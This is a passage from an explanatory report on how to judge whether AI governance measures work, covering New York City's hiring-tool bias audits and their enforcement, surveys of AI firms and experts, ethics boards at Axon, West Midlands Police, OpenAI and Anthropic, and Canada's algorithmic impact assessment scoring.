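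This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the 386 ratios in their reports were above 0.8, because the ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports would contain at least one that did. A vendor and a critic could therefore describe the same audits very differently while both using correct numbers.

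The ratios are often unreliable because many applicants don't state their sex or race. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation as long as they report how many they left out. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced. Suppose the tool also rejected 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded.

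| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| 20 men and 20 women | 42% | 38% | 0.90 |
| All women | 50% | 32% | 0.64 |
| All men | 36% | 45% | 0.79 |

The published ratio of 0.9 is right if men and women were equally likely to leave the question blank. If all 40 people who left it blank were women, the true ratio is about 0.64, well below four-fifths. If all 40 were men, the tool disadvantages men, and the ratio of their rate to women's is just under four-fifths.

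Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if every unrecorded applicant belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit if they all belonged to it and advanced. For the women in the example, the limits are 32% and 61%. Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the recorded applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which the audits don't rule out,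 so neither estimates how many tools are biased.

An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that posts it. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even though one may advance half its applicants and another only the top tenth. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of interview and assessment software. Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably repeat results from the same analyses. Readers of a pooled audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

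When there are too few real applicants, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. Some of these auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually be about equal for all large groups, however biased the tool is, because the tool didn't produce them. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

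Some of these weaknesses go back to how the city wrote the law. For a 2024 paper, Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and interviewed auditors. As Gerchick and colleagues summarise it, industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a tool and keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. The auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. Part of the reason is that employers usually lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the vendor's training data. The auditors also feared that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could cherry-pick their data.

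### Checking the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She said it had received few complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

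In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the agency because operators misrouted them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were complaining about. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Job seekers who never received a notice also would not have known that a tool had assessed them, so they would have had little reason to complain.

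The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, so someone relying on its count might have concluded that 97% of these companies complied. The state's auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results.

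The 17 in the second count were potential violations, and several could belong to one company, so they don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions where Wright and Gerchick work. All 32 had already published an audit. Neither check covered the employers that matter most, those that use a tool and publish nothing.

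The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's office concluded that the agency has this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest in the subject, since their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducted the audits for about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

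The city has since put more effort into enforcement generally. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

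New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect hiring and work. The study covers the city's own employees, so it won't show what Local Law 144 has done at private companies.

### Did discrimination fall?

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination in hiring, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. Better enforcement alone would not settle this, because even flawless audits from every employer the law covers would show how tools treat applicants now, but not how the same employers would have treated them without the law.

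Comparing audits from successive years doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Few gave enough detail to show whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better ratio might come from a fairer tool, a different mix of jobs or a different set of pooled employers.

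A credible estimate would have needed hiring records from before the law, broken down by sex and race. Ideally, the records would start before the November 2021 vote, because employers then had more than a year and a half before the law's start date to change or drop their tools. Researchers would also have needed the same records from similar employers in a city without such a law, such as Boston. They could then have used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Boston's impact ratios from the change in New York's.

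The records would have to cover final hiring decisions, including those at employers that use no software. Otherwise, an employer could replace a biased tool with an equally biased recruiter and disappear from the data, because the law does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. The average ratio among the remaining tools would then improve even though no applicant was better off.

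Even with all this data, the comparison could understate the law's effect, because vendors sell the same tools across the country. If a New York audit led a vendor to fix its software for every customer, applicants in Boston would benefit too, and the subtraction would remove that benefit from the estimate. Researchers could look for larger improvements among employers whose vendors do a lot of business in New York, but they would first need to know which employers use which tools, and the city has no such list.

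Some data from before the law took effect exists, because employers already using a tool needed an audit by that date, and the first audits based on real applicants must have drawn on earlier applications. But these records cover only employers that chose to publish, and their data is often pooled with that of other employers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to a public archive, keep old versions available, and record each tool's version number and the dates of the data, which would make it possible to follow a tool over time. A city planning such a law could also collect a year of selection rates before announcing it, and ask a city without such a law to do the same.

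## Surveys of developers, reviewers and experts

Most AI companies will never host outside reviewers, and few laws make them publish records. Researchers can still question the people who work there. A survey can reach hundreds of small firms at once, but people choose whether to answer and what to admit, and they may not know the reasons for their company's decisions.

### AI principles at startups

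In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI startups whether they had a set of ethical principles and whether those principles had ever caused them any loss. They contacted 3,790 startups worldwide in early 2021, and executives at 225 of them (6%) responded. Of the 160 startups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had principles.

| Action taken because of the principles | Firms | Published share | Share of the 93 firms with principles |
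|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 7% | 11% |

The published shares look low because they include firms that had no principles to act on. More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of these steps. If the answers are accurate, many of these startups acted on their principles rather than only stating them publicly.

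A "no" is harder to interpret, because a startup that never turned down business may have ignored its principles or may never have received an offer that conflicted with them. Firms were also asked whether they had "ever" done these things, and older firms had had more time to do them.

The survey can't show whether principles change what firms do, partly because its questions about costly actions were worded to apply only to firms with principles. A founder who refused a police contract on moral grounds, but had never written any principles down, could not report it. Bessen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.46 between having principles and turning down business, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But if firms without principles can never answer yes, the numbers in the table automatically produce a correlation of about 0.47.

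Other questions allow a fairer comparison. Firms with principles were more likely to encrypt their data and remove identifying details. However, more than 40% of them sold to customers in healthcare and finance. A startup that handles patient records needs encryption whatever its principles say, and its customers may also expect it to have an ethics policy, so customer type may confound the comparison. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that firms might have made even the costly decisions anyway. A randomised experiment on codes of ethics would avoid this problem.

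### Correcting for who answered

With a 6% response rate, the survey's estimate could be far off. If startups with principles were twice as likely to respond as those without, about 41% of the startups contacted would have principles, rather than 58%. This is quite possible, since an executive who has written an ethics policy may be more willing to answer questions about one.

Bessen and colleagues tried to correct for non-response with a two-step method from the economist James Heckman. They first estimated how a startup's age and location affected its chance of responding, using databases that also covered startups that hadn't responded. This gave each firm a score, z, which is higher for firms that were more likely to respond. They then calculated a correction term for each respondent:

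λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The term λ is largest for firms that responded despite a low predicted chance of responding. Such a firm may have had an unmeasured reason to respond, such as a strong interest in ethics, and adding λ to the later calculations is meant to remove the influence of such reasons.

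The method is most convincing when it uses a factor that affects whether a firm responds but isn't directly connected with whether it has principles. Age is a poor candidate because 75% of the firms without principles in the survey were young, compared with 56% of the firms with them. The correction applies only to the study's regressions, so the 58% figure is uncorrected.

The researchers also matched firms with and without principles on age, size and whether they had their headquarters in the United States. They weighted the firms so that both groups had the same mix, and young firms made up 56% of each. This controls for those three characteristics but not for other possible confounders, such as how much the founder cares about ethics.

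After these adjustments, startups that shared data with a technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. Startups with experience of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Bessen and colleagues suggest that technology companies may teach their partners to take ethics seriously, or may prefer partners that already do. The regressions examine which startups adopt principles and don't estimate the effects of adopting them.

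### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more influence over its respondents than a survey of startups does, because it can delay their funding. American universities already have boards that protect research participants, but under federal rules these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Stanford set up the review in 2020 to cover risks to society.

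Researchers applying for a grant from a participating programme must also submit a short statement describing the main risks their project poses to society, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the research design puts those principles into practice. The funder selects proposals on merit and sends them to a panel of faculty from different disciplines. Over one or two weeks, the panel raises further risks and suggests ways to reduce them, and the researchers reply in writing, often with new commitments. The funder releases the money only once this process is complete.

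In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues surveyed the researchers afterwards, and 66% responded (*ESR*, 2021). Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page reports that 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. An interval this wide implies about 26 respondents, 15 of whom said yes. All respondents were willing to submit future projects to the review.

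That last result means little, because researchers who refused would have to give up the funding. The 58% is more informative. Researchers who expect to apply again have a reason to be polite about the panel, but about two in five still said that it had not influenced their design, so they weren't all just being polite. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a new dataset, though, and only four of the researchers interviewed named concrete changes. The survey might also miss some effects, because someone who redesigned a project while writing the first statement, before the panel had seen it, might not credit the review.

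Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the main American funder of basic science, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by late 2024. Bias was an issue in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter doesn't give the number of projects that changed as a result, but it describes some. One team planned an algorithm to predict which new chemicals are toxic, and realised while filling in the statement that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. When the panel asked for stronger measures, the team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help. This is good evidence that the review affected what one team did, though the staff who run the review chose the example.

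Stanford HAI argues that making the review compulsory avoids self-selection. But it also means the programme has no similar funded projects without a review for comparison.

### After the reviewers lose their leverage

Researchers can check promises like these by looking at what people do once the reviewer no longer has power over them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, did this for ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 of which had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared the parts that the flag concerned.

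In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant, and in another 153 they had changed mainly the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. Only 76 papers (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or the removal of identifying details. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

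The 17% may understate how much authors changed their work. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions using titles, authors and abstracts, so the papers that changed most were the hardest to find. They also left out projects that authors abandoned, and papers that the conference accepted, perhaps after the authors had fixed the problem. But some of the 76 might have changed even if they hadn't been flagged.

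The figure is weak evidence of how often Stanford's researchers keep their promises, because they receive feedback before the research begins, when changing it is much easier. But a researcher could do the same check at Stanford by comparing the measures each team proposes, which the panel already records, with the papers and software the team later releases.

### Regular audits and business value

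Surveys of companies can produce impressive numbers that are easy to misread. The business research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees. Organisations that regularly audited or assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. Gartner wrote in its headline that regular assessments "triple the likelihood" of high value.

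Audits might increase the value a company gets from AI, for instance by catching faults before customers notice them. But a large budget, skilled managers or several years of experience with the technology could produce both good audits and good AI. Getting value from AI might also lead to audits, because a company that already makes money from AI has more systems to audit and more reason to protect them. Each respondent described both the audits and the value, so a manager who is proud of the company's AI might exaggerate both.

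In the same survey, organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times as likely to report high value. Companies usually expand what already works, so this does not show that wider use creates value. They may also be more likely to audit AI that already works.

Even if the survey showed that audits increase business value, it wouldn't show that they reduce harm. Gartner could have learned more by asking when each company began its audits and when its AI began to produce value. If the value usually came first, audits can't have been its original cause.

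### What experts recommend

Expert surveys can cover practices that companies have not yet tried. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks), and 51 responded. Almost all respondents (98%) agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models and use red-teaming. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice.

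An expert who says that companies should commission audits is presumably predicting that audits will do more good than harm, but the experts had little outcome data to base that prediction on. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be, because people in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* still described significant disagreement about whether current approaches are sufficient.

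The survey's format made agreement easy. Respondents didn't have to choose between practices or consider their costs, and they took a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Employees of AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did. This may be partly because Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what those companies already did or planned to do.

More recent studies separate some of these judgements. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked 29 European experts how desirable various policies were and, separately, how likely they were. The experts favoured greater citizen participation, for example, but thought it less likely to happen. They broadly agreed that whether European AI law stays useful will depend more on how it is implemented and enforced than on its technical details or scope, a view that fits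 New York's experience with its hiring law.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking for an effect size. In late 2025, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 participants estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate for a world that carried on as usual and another for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". With the mitigations, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

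The researchers described the second world only as one where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Each expert could therefore imagine different policies, so these falls do not estimate what any particular measure would achieve. A cost-effective effort also works by definition, so it is unsurprising that the severity estimates fell for all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

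### Asking about costly decisions

Surveys are much better for finding out how common a practice is, if enough people respond. Among the startups that Bessen and colleagues studied, for instance, 35% had sought expert advice on ethical issues and 27% had offered training on unconscious bias. An executive is likely to know whether their company has done these things.

Interviews can suggest why people skip a practice. Nishi and colleagues interviewed three authors whose papers had been flagged. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. Authors who see review this way will do what is needed to get published and may see no reason to change their research. Three interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but a larger survey could include questions about it.

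Specific questions often get less flattering answers than general ones. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe. Most were familiar with ways to protect privacy, but few could name a concrete case of anyone using the more advanced techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. A survey that asked only about familiarity would have made privacy practices look much better.

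For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 35 IBM developers who build AI agents each chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They then drew a diagram of its causes and consequences, and added the controls meant to prevent the causes or limit the consequences. A diagram like this is hard to fill in with general statements about taking safety seriously.

A better version of the startup survey would have the same questions for every firm, with or without principles. Researchers could ask how many times in the past year an ethical concern had come up about a customer, a dataset or a launch, and how many of those times the firm had refused, dropped or delayed something. If the firm had never done so, the first number would show whether it had ignored its concerns or never had any. Researchers could also ask about the most recent case, including the date, who made the decision and roughly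 how much money the firm lost. People could still lie, but a researcher with access to the firm could check their answers against its contracts and emails.

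## Case studies of ethics boards

Most of the evidence on ethics boards comes from case studies of individual decisions, because few organisations have a board and even fewer publish what it advised. Finding out whether a firm turned down a contract because of its principles, for example, requires a close look at that decision.

### Testing rival stories

In process tracing, researchers compare rival explanations of an event by looking for the traces each would have left if it were true, such as an email or a budget change. A trace is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

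Suppose a company cancels a product after its ethics board objects. A researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the objection mattered and that it didn't. She then finds an email in which the product's manager gives the objection as the reason for cancelling. If the board mattered, the chance of finding such an email might be 0.6, since managers settle many things in conversation. If it didn't matter, the chance might be 0.1, because a manager could use the board as an excuse for dropping a product that was losing money. The researcher multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two:

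New odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.1)

Even odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86% that the board mattered. If she had searched the same files and found no such email, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.9, and even odds would have become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

A press release thanking an ethics board is very weak evidence that the board mattered. If the probability of such a release is 0.9 when the board mattered and 0.8 when it didn't, the release only raises odds of 6 to 1 to 6.75 to 1. A researcher also can't count a second email from the same manager as independent of the first. All these probabilities are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic see which one to dispute.

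### Axon and face recognition

Axon's ethics board is a useful case because the company followed its advice on one prominent issue but not on another. The board could only advise. According to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*, Axon chose the first members and paid each up to $15,000 a year.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to use on police body cameras, and worked less well on women and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces against a database. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded that the company would not sell such products for its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser company Axon isn't down with cops using facial recognition tech*.

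The board may have caused this decision, but Axon may have given up nothing by making it. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. Smith mentioned technological limits as well as ethical concerns, and the board itself had noted that a body camera's battery could not power continuous face scanning through an officer's shift.

Axon also faced political pressure to make the same decision. San Francisco had just banned its public agencies from using face recognition, and The Mercury News (2019) reported that a California bill was awaiting a vote in the state senate. Some of the pressure may have influenced Axon through the board, since EPIC (2018), an American privacy group, and other civil rights organisations had written to the board's members a year earlier, asking them to prevent real-time face recognition. Smith credited the board's recommendation,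 but he would have had good reason to do so even if Axon had never planned a product.

Later events don't settle the question either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial with Axon of face recognition on body cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith told the Associated Press that this was early-stage field research, not a product launch. The board had disbanded by then, and its former chair, Barry Friedman, objected to the trial. Axon might have gone ahead because the board was no longer there to stop it, or because the technology had improved.

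A less famous decision is better evidence that the board had influence, because Axon gave up something it had already built. In 2020, the board reviewed a feature for sending social media posts to the police as evidence. Members worried about privacy and faked videos, and Axon disconnected the feature from its platform for collecting evidence from the public. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* attributes the decision to the board's concerns, and adds that Axon accepted nearly all of the board's advice on a licence-plate reader. However, the Policing Project, a centre at New York University, provided the board's staff, so it was describing the results of its own work.

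### Axon and the Taser drone

In 2021, Axon told its ethics board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. The board considered only a small pilot, in which police would use the drone where they might otherwise shoot someone, and designed safeguards for it, including a lock that only a supervisor could release. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place.

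Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The board had never evaluated this use and heard about the announcement only shortly beforehand. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

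Axon followed the board's advice in 2019 but not in 2022. The board's formal power and the chief executive were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference, but several other things had changed.

| | Face recognition, 2019 | Taser drones, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the advice would cost Axon | A product nobody there was building | A project already under way |
| Chief executive's view | Shared some of the concerns | Had promoted the idea in a 2019 book |
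| Outside events | Bans and proposed bans | A school shooting that made action seem urgent |
| Agreement on the board | Full board | 8–4 |
| Board's reasoning | Published | Not yet explained to Axon |

Two decisions can't show which of these differences mattered most. Smith's attachment to the idea is a plausible candidate, because his book already contained a story about a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. The withdrawn social media feature suggests the board could stop a finished product, but there is no sign that Smith cared nearly as much about that feature.

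Nine of the twelve members resigned four days after the announcement, and Axon paused the project the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The timing suggests that the resignations contributed to the decision. But Smith also referred to public concerns in a statement quoted by Government Fleet. He called the school drone "an idea, not a product", so Axon may have given up little by pausing it.

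The Markup found that Axon was still exploring Taser drones a year after the pause and had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, although it had not shipped any Taser drones to customers. Axon had replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives, and the company's website had no public reports from the council. Resigning may have delayed the project, but it also left the members with no say in what Axon did next.

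### West Midlands Police

The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, an English force, has a much fuller public record, because it publishes most of its papers and minutes. The force and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up the committee in 2019 to advise on projects that use data analysis and AI. The committee's advice is not binding, and the chief constable decides what the force uses.

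*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) reviews the first 18 projects the committee considered, between April 2019 and September 2020. The force's Data Analytics Lab submitted 13, a national police analytics programme submitted four, and the Home Office submitted one, a face recognition pilot. Most of the other 17 either made predictions, such as who might commit a serious crime, or explored patterns, such as links between people in drug networks.

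The committee advised against one of the national programme's models, Most Serious Violence, mainly because at best 38% of its positive predictions were correct. The programme shelved it. A police interviewee later said this was partly because of the committee, but the developers had also found a coding error that had made the model look more accurate than it was, and they might well have dropped it for that reason alone. The Lab itself dropped another project, on community tension, after finding it could not link reports of tension to violence. A count of abandoned projects would therefore overstate the committee's influence.

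For a later study, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the police and the Lab, and ten community representatives. They also read the committee's papers and observed two of the Lab's tools. Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so she has a stake in the findings. According to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis.

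The best-documented change concerns a model that estimates whether known offenders will go on to more harmful crimes. Committee members worried that data on police stops and searches would bring racial bias into it. The Lab then removed the records of searches that had found nothing. The briefing papers confirm the removal, and police interviewees credited the committee with it. One interviewee said the change had not made the model less accurate.

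The documents don't support every such claim. One committee member said the committee had got the Lab to build the same model only from data on people who had been charged, not on mere suspects. But the minutes and papers suggest that the original version had never included mere suspects, so the Lab may have already made that choice. Without the documents, a researcher would probably have counted this as a second success.

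Complaints can be more convincing evidence of a committee's influence than praise, because someone who thinks the committee has too much influence has little reason to invent examples of it. One police interviewee objected that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for a permission that the committee had no authority to give. Another interviewee said that Lab staff warn colleagues when they aren't willing to submit a proposal to the committee as it stands, which suggests that the committee changes some projects before it sees them.

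The committee knows much less about what happens after a project is approved. It has no power to check whether the force follows its advice, and projects don't routinely return to it once officers are using them. It can also miss problems in projects that do return. When the Lab evaluated the offender model in 2022, only 38% of the people it had flagged as likely to commit high-harm crimes had done so, a lower share than in early tests. The same precision had counted against the violence model, but the minutes record no comment on the offender model's decline. The committee may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, since officers made little use of the offender model and the Lab was already rebuilding it.

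The committee has since been renamed. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* says that members' concerns led the force to tell callers when they are talking to an AI chatbot, and that later redesigns let callers bypass it and speak to a person. The panel's account of its own influence needs the same checking as the claim about suspects. Even the well-supported changes are evidence only about what developers decide, the third link in the chain, because none of these studies measured whether policing became fairer or less harmful.

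### Boards with formal power

Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after thousands of employees signed a petition against one of its eight members. The council never met, so its collapse is evidence about how Google chose the members, not about whether their advice would have worked.

Some bodies at frontier developers can do more than advise. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who removed him lost their seats.

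The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman over safety concerns, although people often describe his return as a defeat for AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support from staff and investors to keep him from returning.

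OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. It can delay a model's release until the company deals with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments to preserve this role. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

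If the committee never used its veto, that would be as hard to interpret as a clean audit report. Staff may have fixed problems before the committee met, or its members may have been unwilling to delay a launch. Researchers could use process tracing to distinguish these explanations if they had the safety evidence the committee received, the questions it asked and the changes staff made before release.

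The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, have used their main formal power, which is to choose some of its directors. They have appointed several, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. In April 2026, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board. But this power affects safety only if these directors make different decisions than directors chosen by investors would, and the appointments alone aren't evidence that they do. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

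Anthropic's decision to replace its safety framework in February 2026 would be a good test. The previous version required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, so a record of that consultation could show whether the trustees objected to anything and whether the text changed as a result.

### The cases nobody hears about

Journalists are more likely to cover an ethics board that collapses than one that quietly improves a product. Suppose 10 out of 100 boards fail publicly, and journalists cover eight of these but only five of the other 90. Someone relying on news reports would know of 13 boards, eight of which failed, and would conclude that the failure rate is 62%, when it is actually 10%.

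Boards' own accounts can have the opposite bias. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists several decisions the nine members had influenced, but mentions only in passing that Axon had rejected their advice before, without describing that advice.

Confidentiality can hide a board's greatest successes. Axon's board members signed agreements that let them discuss a technology only after the company had made it public, so they had to keep quiet about any product Axon abandoned before then. If they had persuaded the company to drop a seriously harmful product early in development, the public might never have known. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because proposals that staff never submit don't appear in the board's minutes.

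Published minutes let Oswald review all the projects that the West Midlands committee considered over 18 months, whatever became of them, so dramatic cases didn't dominate the sample. But the minutes are not verbatim, the public versions leave out sensitive discussions, and no public document systematically records whether the police force followed the committee's advice. Oswald and colleagues recommend recording how the advice affected each project. The most useful log would contain the proposal as staff first submitted it, the board's advice, the organisation's reply and a description of what it eventually put into use.

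Researchers could study deterrence by asking staff which proposals they had dropped or rewritten before a review, and checking the answers against early drafts. Companies that can't publish such details without revealing trade secrets could let an outside reviewer read the log and publish only totals, such as how many releases a board considered, how many changes it requested and how many the company made.

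Choosing cases before anyone knows how they will turn out would reduce the bias towards scandals. A researcher could list every ethics board and safety committee at AI developers this year, write down in advance what would count as influence, and follow all of them for five years. Some boards would probably disband without announcement, and the researcher would have to find out why.

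## Case studies of impact assessments and internal audits

Canada's federal government makes its departments publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can read more about them than about most ethics boards. An assessment is supposed to make developers think about harm while they can still change the system. So far, researchers have learned a lot about the contents of these documents but much less about what changes result from them.

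### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as those on visas and benefits.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that departments must complete has 65 questions about risk, which carry up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, which carry up to 77. If R is the number of risk points and M the number of mitigation points, the score is:

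R / 169, if M is below 80% of 77

0.85 × R / 169, if M is 80% of 77 or more

The score places the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements, among others:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
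| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a system has 90 risk points. With 61 mitigation points, it scores 53% and falls into Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. One more mitigation point lowers the score to 45% and moves the system to Level II, which doesn't have that requirement. That point might come from a privacy measure that does nothing to make up for the loss of a human decision-maker.

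The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A team that never looked for a risk can therefore end up at a lower level than a team that looked and found one.

### Few assessments, some of them late

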